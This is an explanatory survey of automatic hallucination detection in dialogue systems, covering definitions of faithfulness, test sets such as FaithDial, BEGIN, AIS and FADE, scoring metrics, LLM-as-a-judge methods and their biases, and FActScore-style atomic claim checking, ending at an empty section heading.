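# Automatic hallucination detection in dialogue systems by judge models, atomic claims and turn-based verification

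## What counts as a hallucination in a conversation

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people, such as a customer-service bot or a general assistant like ChatGPT. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next words. Such a model writes equally fluently whether or not it has any grounds for what it writes, and researchers call the groundless statements hallucinations. Nobody can check every reply of a widely used system by hand, so researchers have built automatic detectors. Some use a second language model to judge the whole reply. Others split the reply into small statements and check each one, or go through the conversation in order, recording what earlier turns established.

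Comparing detectors requires some agreement on what they should detect, and that agreement is limited. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

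### Supported, or true

Much of the confusion comes from conflating two questions: whether the text given to the system supports the reply, and whether the reply is true. Kim and colleagues trace the early use of the word in language processing to the question of support. Truth became a rival standard with large language models, which people question about anything, often without a source text.

Support makes sense as a standard only where there is a text, and retrieval-augmented generation provides one. When the user sends a message, the system first searches a collection of documents for relevant passages. It then puts these passages into the model's input together with the conversation so far, and the model writes its reply from both. The retrieved passage is the reference text, the text on which the reply ought to rest. (A turn is one speaker's contribution to the conversation; a reply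 is the assistant's turn.)

Research on detection in this setting has mostly judged statements by whether a source supports them, rather than by whether they are true. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, a comparison of detectors, call a text consistent if all its factual information agrees with the reference text, whether or not that information is true in the real world. They argue that this task is better defined, because judgments of truth in general vary with a person's knowledge and beliefs. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offer an informal test, which is whether a reader would still affirm the statement with "according to the source" in front of it. They leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation, so a reply that faithfully repeats an error in its source passes.

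*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness formally. Let K be the set of statements that the system has as its knowledge at a given turn, and let u be the reply. The reply is faithful if and only if K has a non-empty subset Γ such that Γ ⊨ u, which means that the statements in Γ cannot all be true while the reply is false. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), whose turn-based method appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, uses a wider range of evidence and defines a hallucination as a statement that the available evidence or the conversation itself contradicts or fails to support.

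Under any of these definitions, a hallucination can be true. For example, a medical assistant that adds the correct dosage from memory has hallucinated if the leaflet it retrieved contains no dosage. A detector that has only the leaflet cannot distinguish the correct dosage from a wrong one.

### One reply, several kinds of statement

In an invented example, a visitor to Paris asks an assistant who built the Eiffel Tower, how far up visitors can go and how long the queue is. The search step returns a single sentence stating that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair. The assistant replies: "Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair. Visitors can go up to three levels. It is loveliest at dusk. I don't know how long the queue is today."

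The reply contains four claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. The reference text supports the claim about the builder, so that claim is verified. The three levels exist, but the reference text doesn't mention them, so that claim lacks evidence. The remark about dusk is an opinion, which no passage could settle. The sentence about the queue is an abstention, because the assistant states that it does not know. If the assistant had written 1899 for the date, the reference text would have contradicted it, which is a different failure from lacking evidence.

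A detector that returns one verdict for the whole reply needs a rule for combining these. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail the entire reply if any part of it went beyond the source, and by that rule the mention of three levels fails the reply about the tower. The remarks about dusk and the queue are harder to classify, and a test set's policy on opinions and abstentions can change a detector's measured accuracy considerably. Even the formal definition is not always applied strictly. In one FaithDial conversation, a user asks whether the assistant surfs, and the corrected reply begins by explaining that a virtual bot cannot. That reply counts as faithful, although nothing in the accompanying snippet about surfing entails the explanation.

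### Why conversation is hard to check

A line of dialogue often depends on earlier turns for its meaning, while an encyclopedia sentence can usually be understood on its own. Rashkin and colleagues use the example of a user who asks about George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", and then asks how old Harrison was when it came out. The system answers "he was 25 years old". To check this against a source, the checker must first work out who "he" is and which moment the answer refers to. The full claim is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. If the system answers only "25 years old", which linguists call ellipsis, the checker doesn't even have a full sentence to work with. The source gives Harrison's birth date in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968, so the checker also has to calculate his age.

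Speakers sometimes make a claim by treating it as already settled. Lewis and colleagues give the reply "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", which is on its surface about the speaker's ignorance but also presupposes a claim about embroidery that could be false. Questions can also imply claims. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a test set for fact-checking in dialogue, includes the response "Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?" to a question about Ireland and labels it as refuted. The definition by Rashkin and colleagues would not cover this response, since it applies to declarative statements and leaves questions for later work.

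The evidence for some replies lies in an earlier turn. In a FaithDial conversation that Lewis and colleagues reproduce, the assistant first mentions that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. Some turns later it compares him with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. By then the reference text is a passage about Jackson. It supports what the reply says about Jackson, but only the earlier conversation supports what the reply says about Elvis.

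Fact and opinion are also hard to tell apart in casual speech. Gupta and colleagues asked annotators whether each response contained anything verifiable, and agreement on the human-written and machine-generated responses was only low to moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of the difficult cases was a response calling Guns N' Roses the greatest rock band of all time.

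Detectors that predate current language models had these problems too. The main types were entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and question-answering checks. Q², for example, turns a reply into questions, answers them from the source and compares those answers with the reply. In *TRUE*, these two types did best among 12 metrics on 11 datasets, though every approach had trouble with long inputs and personal statements.

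### Four test sets

To evaluate a detector, researchers need replies that are already labeled. Lewis and colleagues drew samples from four collections that differ in who wrote the replies, what counted as evidence, and how common hallucination is.

People wrote the replies in FaithDial. The dataset is based on Wizard of Wikipedia, a 2019 corpus in which one crowd worker, the "apprentice", asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", answers with the help of Wikipedia. For FaithDial, new workers compared each wizard turn with the snippet it was based on, which averaged about 27 tokens (words or word pieces), and rewrote the turns that went beyond the snippet. For example, one wizard claimed to love surfing, but the snippet only defined the sport. Dziri and colleagues found that 71.4% of the original replies were hallucinated and 20.9% were faithful; the rest were bland or uncooperative. In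 a check of 500 rewritten replies, 5.6% were hallucinated. Using the rewritten replies instead of the originals therefore reverses the label balance. Lewis and colleagues describe their sample as naturally occurring hallucinations, which fits the originals.

To build BEGIN, a dataset of machine-generated replies, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) trained four models on each of three dialogue corpora and collected 12,288 replies, as described in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. Three annotators per reply saw the knowledge snippet, the previous turn and the reply. They marked 70.1% of replies as not attributable to the snippet, 23.5% as fully attributable and 6.4% as generic, a class for replies such as "I don't know about that". If generic replies are counted as failures in a two-way labelling, the failure share rises to 76.5%. Lewis and colleagues describe BEGIN as replies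 from two models, GPT-2 and T5, on Wizard of Wikipedia alone, which matches an older edition. In the part of that edition used in *TRUE*, 33.7% of 836 sentences were consistent with their source and 66.3% were not.

AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) is an annotation scheme by Rashkin and colleagues, and the name is now also used for the replies they annotated with it. The conversational part contains replies written by humans and by several models, based on Wizard of Wikipedia and QReCC, a collection of question-answering conversations. Five annotators read the conversation and the reply and judged whether they could understand the reply before they saw the source document or sentence. The results varied widely depending on who or what wrote the reply. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 92.4% of the replies from a T5 model trained to stay close to its evidence were attributable, compared with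 15.6% of the human replies. No overall share has been published, but pooling the figures for the individual models and the human replies gives about 41% not attributable among the replies that annotators could interpret, or about 52% if uninterpretable replies are counted as failures.

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) built FADE, described in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, by adding artificial errors to human chats about films, music, sport and books. The evidence is a knowledge graph, a database of triples such as "The Dark Knight, directed by, Christopher Nolan". A program swaps names in some of the human replies, for example making Steven Spielberg the director, and the swap determines the label. To set a realistic rate of hallucination, Das and colleagues first had annotators check 800 GPT-2 replies against the knowledge-graph facts and the conversation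 history. Between 21% and 37% contained a hallucination, depending on how the model picked its words, and FADE's "observed" mix uses the average, 27.5%. The replies in this mix are human replies, some with swapped names, although Lewis and colleagues, who used it, describe them as GPT-2 output. A reply with no swap counts as clean, even if its writer included opinions or unsupported facts.

### Scoring a detector

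Suppose a detector judges 100 replies, of which 70 are hallucinated according to the human labels. The counts are invented.

| Human label | Detector flags the reply | Detector passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Supported | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here (56 + 21)/100, or 77%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are hallucinated, here 56/65, or 86%. Recall is the share of hallucinated replies that the detector flags, here 56/70, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). It is 83% here and drops sharply if either P or R is low.

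A program that calls every reply hallucinated without reading it would have an accuracy of 70% on the same replies. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy obtained by always giving the most common label, and a detector has to beat it before its accuracy means much. F1 on hallucinated replies barely separates the program from the working detector. The program has perfect recall and 70% precision, so its F1 is 82%, one point below the detector's. Macro-F1 separates them better because it is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, which gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. The working detector has an F1 of 65% on supported replies and a macro-F1 of 74%. The program never labels a reply as supported, so it scores zero on that label and its macro-F1 is 41%. The gap between the baseline's accuracy and its macro-F1 widens with more labels. Lewis and colleagues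 had people sort 888 claims into five categories, and always answering "verified" is right for 47% of them, with a macro-F1 of 13%.

Lewis and colleagues report accuracy on their four main samples without a majority baseline, but the label shares in the original datasets can be used to estimate one. The estimates below are ranges to allow for doubtful cases, such as bland, generic or uninterpretable replies, and for the two editions of BEGIN.

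| Test set | Labelled turns in the VISTA sample | Which turns carry labels | Most common label | Estimated majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial (original replies) | 2,229 | every assistant turn | hallucinated | 71–79% |
| BEGIN | 500 | final turn only | hallucinated | 66–77% |
| AIS | 500 | final turn only | depends on the uninterpretable replies | 52–59% |
| FADE (observed mix) | 639 | several turns in some conversations | not hallucinated | about 72% |

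If the samples are random, the figures for the sets of 500 could be off by about four points in either direction by chance, and the figure for FaithDial by less. A detector that flags too readily will score well on FaithDial and BEGIN, where most replies should be flagged, but will be less accurate on FADE.

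## Asking one model to judge the whole reply

The simplest detector to build is a second language model with a prompt. It gets roughly what a human annotator would (the conversation, the reference text and the reply) and returns a verdict. Researchers call this model the judge model and the method LLM (large language model)-as-a-judge. The method needs no labeled training data, and anyone who can write a page of instructions can set it up.

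### From prompt to hallucination rate

Lewis and colleagues used such a judge as a baseline for VISTA and published the prompt. In it, they tell the model that it is a careful and impartial evaluator who must decide whether the retrieved documents fully support the answer. They define an answer as "faithful" if every factual statement in it has direct support in the documents or follows logically from them, and as "hallucinated" if it contains any factual claim that is neither in the documents nor inferable from them. They instruct the model to read the documents, compare each factual element of the answer with them, decide, and briefly explain the decision. The prompt ends with the conversation so far, the documents, the answer, and a question about whether the answer contains any hallucinated content.

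The model outputs a short record in JSON (a text format that programs can read), with one field for the verdict and one for the explanation. For the reply about the Eiffel Tower, the right verdict is "hallucinated", and a good explanation would be that the document doesn't mention three levels. A program counts the verdicts, and people can read the explanations to look into surprising results. Because language models write from left to right and the verdict comes first, the explanation can't influence it unless the model reasons before it answers.

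Small choices in this prompt affect the verdicts on real replies. The prompt includes the conversation, but only the documents count as support. Under a literal reading of the definitions, the reply that compares Elvis Presley with Michael Jackson therefore fails, although an earlier turn supports the part about Elvis. The definitions also cover only factual statements. Lewis and colleagues write that they instruct the judge to treat opinions and abstentions as unverifiable too, but the published prompt has no such instruction. The verdict on a remark like the one about dusk therefore depends on how a particular model interprets the word "factual".

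A dialogue system's measured hallucination rate is the share of its replies that the judge flags. Suppose h is the true share of hallucinated replies, r is the judge's recall, and f is the share of supported replies that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = rh + f(1 − h).

The invented detector in the previous section has r = 80% and f = 30% (9 of 30). On its own test set, where h is 70%, it reports 65%, which is close to the true rate. On a system that hallucinates in 10% of its replies, it reports 35%. Comparisons between systems are safer. As long as r and f stay the same and r is larger, the system that hallucinates more gets the higher rate, although the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by r − f, here one half. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports differences and rankings instead of absolute faithfulness scores, after a test in which changing the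 judge model changed many verdicts.

### Variants

Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no. In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, in which GPT-4 scores a text on qualities such as coherence, and scored rubrics are still in use. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), for example, describes one for multi-turn business support that restricts the judge to the supplied evidence. A score can distinguish a reply with one error from a wholly invented one, but counting hallucinations still requires choosing a cut-off.

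Other judges have to identify the error. *HalluDial* (2024) tested whether models could locate and explain hallucinations in dialogue. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINAL, a benchmark for the same skill in summaries. The judge gets a source document and a summary and describes every inconsistency in its own words. One summary gives Neil Armstrong's and Buzz Aldrin's ages as 39 and the date of their Moon landing as July 16, 1969, but in the source Armstrong is 38 and the landing is on July 20. GPT-4o then matches the judge's descriptions with errors that human annotators had listed. The best of the four models tested, all from 2024, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.67. It missed about a third of the errors, and about a third of the errors it reported were wrong. Reasoning step by step before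 answering raised the four models' average F1 from 0.46 to 0.60, which is a reason to avoid formats that put the verdict first.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) has the judge list the claims in a reply and decide which are supported. The hallucination score is one minus the share of claims the judge accepts. If a judge found four claims in the Eiffel Tower reply and accepted only the one about the builder, the score would be 0.75. This is close to atomic checking, except that the judge splits and checks the claims in a single call, with the whole reply in view. The judge may also draw on general knowledge, so the score mixes whether claims are supported with whether they are true.

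Judges can also compare conversations. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, generated pairs of multi-turn conversations about the same document and planted a flaw in a single turn of one conversation. The flaw might be an invented answer to a question the document leaves open, or a contradiction of an earlier turn. A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, so lucky guesses are rare. The results rank the judges, but this kind of comparison doesn't measure how often a dialogue system hallucinates.

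Finally, several judges can form a panel. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. They gave each claim, with the video's transcript and description, to three models from different companies and asked whether the video supported it. All three agreed on 87.7% of the claims. A majority vote could settle the rest, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with each other on more than 96% of the claims, so their votes would decide nearly every case, whatever the verdict of GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three.

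### What a single call gains

A single call is cheap. In RankJudge, the open-weight model gemma-4-31b read two entire conversations and returned its verdict for $0.0023. The judge also has the whole conversation available. To check "he was 25 years old", it can use the earlier turns to identify George Harrison and the album, without a separate step that rewrites the sentence.

Judging the whole reply also avoids losing information by splitting it into claims. In one of Peisakhovsky and colleagues' examples, police in the source investigated Philips for a month and let it continue operating, but in the summary they ordered Amazon to cease operations. If a program extracts the summary's version as one claim and labels it unsupported, the label doesn't show whether the company, the order or the police is wrong. A judge that describes errors in its own words can list the wrong company and the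 invented order as separate errors. On FINAL, step-by-step judging in one call had a slightly higher average F1 than a pipeline modeled on FActScore (0.60 against 0.55).

A detector trained for the task doesn't necessarily do better than a prompted judge. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared six detectors on TRIVIA+, their set of 3,224 answers that three models wrote from retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a hand-written prompt had the highest F1, at 0.69. A smaller model they fine-tuned on labeled examples reached 0.66.

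### Errors and biases

A single verdict doesn't show how much of a reply is verified. When Lewis and colleagues had people label each claim in 227 turns, nearly half of the claims were verified, but 83% of the turns contained at least one that was not. A rule that fails any turn with an unverified claim would fail all of those turns, including any whose only unverified claim is an opinion. Asking a yes-or-no question also seems to make judges less thorough. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked models for direct verdicts on summaries and also had the same models list errors, counting a summary as faulty if its list had any entries. The direct verdicts had higher precision, but they missed more faulty summaries and had a lower F1.

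A prompt's wording affects how well the judge performs, and careful revision can make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues added three misjudged examples to their prompt and ran it through an automatic prompt optimizer from Anthropic. On RAGTruth, an older set of answers based on web passages, the optimized prompt raised recall from 0.86 to 0.96 but cut precision from 0.48 to 0.37 and accuracy from 0.81 to 0.70. Their scores imply that only about 18% of these answers were hallucinated, so labeling every answer as free of hallucination would be about 82% accurate, better than either prompt.

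A prompt can also overfit the examples used to write it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a judge prompt revised against 540 human-labeled items, with a DeepSeek model as the judge. On 108 new items, DeepSeek's weighted kappa with the human labels, a measure of agreement beyond chance that gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 0.56 to 0.35. A Kimi model stayed at 0.71 on the same task. Tang and colleagues tried four revised prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, with hints, decision rules or step-by-step reasoning, but none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6 with the default prompt. They recommend changing the judge instead of the prompt.

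Judges also differ in how strict they are. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.82, so it flagged about 48% of the answers, while annotators found hallucinations in about 35%. In the video study, the share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7% depending on the judge. Most of the difference comes from borderline cases. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to its strict reading of "overstated". Grok made the opposite mistake more often, passing 14 claims that the same annotator rejected and flagging 6 that the annotator accepted.

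The most serious kind of leniency is toward true additions. Among the errors that all four models missed on FINAL, the most common were correct facts absent from the source. For example, one source mentions a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. To test whether the models missed such details because they were true, Peisakhovsky and colleagues had annotators replace them with similar but false ones. GPT-4o caught 88% of the altered versions. The source supported neither the true details nor the false ones, so the model must have been checking them partly against what it had learned in training. Such a judge would tend to pass the medical assistant's correct but unsupported dosage. The same models were too strict in other ways. They flagged facts that the summary left out, despite an instruction to check only what it contained,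 and they often failed to recognize simple deductions from the source.

A judge model makes more errors when the reference text is long. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.71 for texts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for texts over 5,000.

If a judge favors replies from its own model family, comparisons between systems also become unreliable, because r and f no longer stay the same across systems. In RankJudge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked second among 21 judges when it had also generated the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated them, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 hardly changed. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference. But the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a preference for its own style would not favor either one. The advantage may instead come from recognizing the kind of flaw that the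 model itself inserts. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) provides a more direct check. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, agreed with human annotators about as well on its own answers as on those of GPT-5-nano. That is reassuring, but it covers only one pair of models, and using a judge from a different family is an easy precaution.

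Small models tend to be poor judges, though size is only a rough guide. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares several judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. In Cherif's experiments, which used answers from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the judge gave almost every answer the same score and rated hallucinated answers slightly better than correct ones. In RankJudge, weak judges relied too heavily on a single diagnosis. The weakest judge's share of "evasion" verdicts was 42 percentage points too high.

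Yet Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge in *Averaging Bias*, was the least accurate of the eight models that Lewis and colleagues tested as judges on FaithDial, at 36%. With the same prompt, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reached 56%, GPT-5 65% and Llama-3.1-70B 73%. If 71% to 79% of those replies are hallucinated, as estimated earlier, Qwen3-32B must have missed at least about half of the hallucinated ones. FaithDial's chatty replies differ greatly from sentences in a summary, so high accuracy on one kind of text is weak evidence of high accuracy on the other.

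### How often judges agree with people

The usual way to validate a judge is to have people label a sample of the same items. Studies report either the percentage of matching labels or Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides handed out their labels at random in the same proportions as before. The correction can be large. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Claude Opus 4.7 rescored 220 answers that GPT-5.1 had already scored for faithfulness. The two models fell on the same side of the cut-off for 78% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.35, because chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement. In the video study, half the claims in each human-checked sample were ones that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and half were ones it had rejected. Chance agreement with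 Gemini is therefore 50%, and its 90% and 95% agreement with the two annotators corresponds to kappas of about 0.80 and 0.90.

The tasks in recent validation studies vary widely in difficulty. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to mark short trivia answers right or wrong and had five people check a sample. Sharma and colleagues' judge decided whether an answer was faithful to a supplied passage, and two annotators used the same rubric. In *FACTUM* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B checked whether sources supported the citations in long answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers four-turn conversations in which a user disputes the assistant's claim. Its judge, Llama-3.3-70B, read the whole conversation and classified what happened to the claim.

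| Study | What the judge decided | Items checked by people | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | whether a short trivia answer is correct | 100 | 99% |
| Sharma and colleagues | whether an answer is faithful to a passage | 150 | κ = 0.80 and 0.86 (two annotators) |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | whether a video supports a claim | 102 and 101 | 80–90% and 90–95% (three judges, two annotators) |
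| *FACTUM* | whether a source supports a citation in a long answer | 100 | κ = 0.68 |
| Chen and colleagues | whether retrieved text supports a whole answer | test portion of 3,224 | 75% |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | what becomes of a disputed claim over four turns | 320 | κ = 0.52 |

The studies used different judges and different mixes of labels, so the exact order of the rows means little. But the drop from trivia to support is large enough to take seriously, and there are good reasons to expect it. A trivia answer is usually a name or a date, which the judge compares with a known answer. A known answer also helps outside dialogue. In *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), a code judge that was given a note explaining why each programming request can't be met matched 130 of 138 human labels. To judge support, the model first has to find the relevant passage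 or conclude that there isn't one. It then has to decide how much inference to allow, and people disagree about that, for example about whether "many patients" supports "most patients".

A judge that looks quite accurate on single claims can also be far too strict on whole replies, because its errors add up. The human-labeled turns in Lewis and colleagues' study contained 3.9 claims on average. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will fail 19% of fully supported replies with four claims (1 − 0.95⁴) and 34% of those with eight (1 − 0.95⁸).

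Part of the disagreement arises because people also disagree with each other. In *FACTUM*, two human assessors had a kappa of 0.71, barely above the judge's 0.68. In the four-turn conversations, the kappa was 0.54 between two people and 0.52 between judge and human. Those figures suggest that the categories were hard to apply, but even when both people had chosen the same one of four outcomes, the judge matched them only 45% of the time. The figure rose to 85% when the four outcomes were reduced to two, whether the assistant kept its claim or dropped it.

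*SimXAI* (2026) reports how often a judge model agreed with human annotators in a conversational system that answers users' questions about other AI models' predictions. They agreed about 90% of the time on whether a reply was faithful to the output of the system's tools. Agreement on whether a user's question depended on earlier turns was equally high in conversations about sentiment analysis, but only 77% in those about heart-rate prediction.

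## Splitting a reply into atomic claims and checking each one

A judge that returns one verdict per reply gives the same verdict to a reply with one error as to a reply that is entirely wrong. FActScore, on which most later work on atomic checking builds, instead returns the share of a text's atomic claims that are supported. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed it for biographies that language models write from memory or with a search engine. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one verdict per sentence would also have been too crude.

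### The method and its formula

FActScore rates a biography by checking each of its claims, or "atomic facts". A program splits the biography into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into atomic facts. For each fact, a search program picks five passages of at most 256 tokens from the person's Wikipedia page. A model then receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?", and the more probable of the two words is the verdict. The score is the share of facts judged true.

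In symbols, let M be the model under test, x a prompt, y = M(x) the reply, A(y) the list of atomic facts in the reply, and C the knowledge source. The score of one reply is

f(y) = (1/|A(y)|) Σ I[C supports a],

where the sum runs over every fact a in A(y), and I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score of the model is the average over a set of prompts X:

FActScore(M) = E[f(M(x)) | M responds to x], for x in X.

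The condition after the bar means that prompts the model declines to answer drop out of the average.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions: whether C supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact has the same weight, and the information in C neither conflicts nor overlaps. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold fairly well there, as biographies are mostly specific and seldom a matter of opinion. The first assumption still fails sometimes. When two people labeled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which model wrote the biographies, and about 70% of their disagreements came from facts that were debatable. For example, Wikipedia has a page titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but the metal detector, for which Fischer is known, had existed for decades before Fischer patented one. Wikipedia also occasionally contradicts itself,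 as when it gives two different years for the start of Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See.

The score measures only precision. A biography of Mary I of England can contain only supported facts and still leave out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

### A worked example

In the study's biography of the performer Ylona Garcia, one sentence lists three television shows in which she supposedly appeared. The sentence breaks down into eight facts, and human annotators gave each fact one of three labels.

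| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Ylona Garcia appeared in various TV shows | supported |
| She appeared in *ASAP* | supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | supported |
| She appeared in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television show | irrelevant |
| She appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
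| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | irrelevant |

Four of the eight facts have support, so the sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. Without the irrelevant facts it would score 4/6, or 67%.

*Maalaala Mo Kaya* is indeed a TV show, but a description of it is irrelevant to Garcia's biography if she was never in it. Each unsupported appearance therefore also causes a dependent fact to lose credit. If Wikipedia had confirmed that she appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, both facts about the show would have counted as supported, and the score would have been 6/8, or 75%. This one error lowers the score by 25 points, twice the intended weight of a single fact. Conversely, one true appearance on *ASAP* earns credit for two more easy facts.

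Min and colleagues include irrelevant facts in the denominator when they calculate scores. They report 42.5% for InstructGPT (a 2022 model from OpenAI), 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Based on the study's label shares, excluding irrelevant facts would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%, widening the gap between them from about 13 percentage points to about 20.

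### The automatic estimator

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, because each one contained 26 to 41 facts on average. So Min and colleagues tested several automatic evaluators against the human labels. The models date from 2022 and 2023, which makes the results mostly of historical interest now, but they show how misleading an overall score can be.

The evaluators used either ChatGPT or Inst-LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter open model further trained to follow instructions. Each model ran with and without Wikipedia passages. Some evaluators also used nonparametric probability (NP), which hides each token of a fact in turn and measures how well a model that draws on stored text can fill the gap. When an evaluator combined NP with a language model, a fact passed only if both accepted it. The first three number columns below give the error in the overall score, in percentage points. The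 last three give the F1 for identifying individual unsupported facts.

| Evaluator | Error, InstructGPT | Error, ChatGPT | Error, PerplexityAI | F1, InstructGPT | F1, ChatGPT | F1, PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| Inst-LLaMA, no passages | 7.1 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
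| NP alone | 14.8 | 13.7 | 1.4 | 70.0 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages and NP | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT, passages and NP | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

Without retrieved passages, ChatGPT labeled so many of InstructGPT's facts as true that it estimated the score at 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from human labels. Adding passages reduced its error from 39.6 points to 5.1. For Inst-LLaMA, passages improved the F1 on all three models but roughly doubled the overall error on two of them. NP helped Inst-LLaMA with claims that merely sound plausible. For example, even with passages, the language model labeled the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as true, apparently because of the name, while NP detected the error using a passage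 that called Oboh a Canadian architect.

The evaluator that judged individual facts more accurately often estimated the overall score less accurately. On biographies written by ChatGPT, ChatGPT with passages as the evaluator had an F1 of 80.2 and an overall error of 6.8 points. Inst-LLaMA with passages and NP had a lower F1 of 70.5, but an overall error of only 0.4 points. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were unsupported facts that it marked as supported, so too few mistakes in the other direction offset them. Suppose 58 of 100 facts are supported. An evaluator that marks seven unsupported facts as supported and makes no other mistakes gives a score of 65%, while one that makes 12 mistakes in each direction gives the correct score of 58%. Even random verdicts came closer to InstructGPT's true score than Inst-LLaMA with passages did.

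Min and colleagues report an error of under 2% for the estimator, but they chose the best evaluator separately for each model to get that figure. For a new model, which has no human labels to guide that choice, they recommend running two evaluators and comparing the results. Across 13 sources of biographies (twelve models and human writers), the scores from the two best evaluators had a correlation of 0.99, so rankings are more reliable than absolute scores. Neither rankings nor absolute scores are much use for detecting hallucinations in a particular reply. The F1 on single facts is a better guide there, because a short reply contains too few facts for errors to cancel out.

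Automatic scores for individual biographies are still inexact with newer models. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran three later atomic-checking methods on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies, using open-weight models of up to 744 billion parameters. The automatic scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.86 to 0.91, but for an individual biography they were off by 8 to 10 percentage points on average.

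### Where splitting goes wrong

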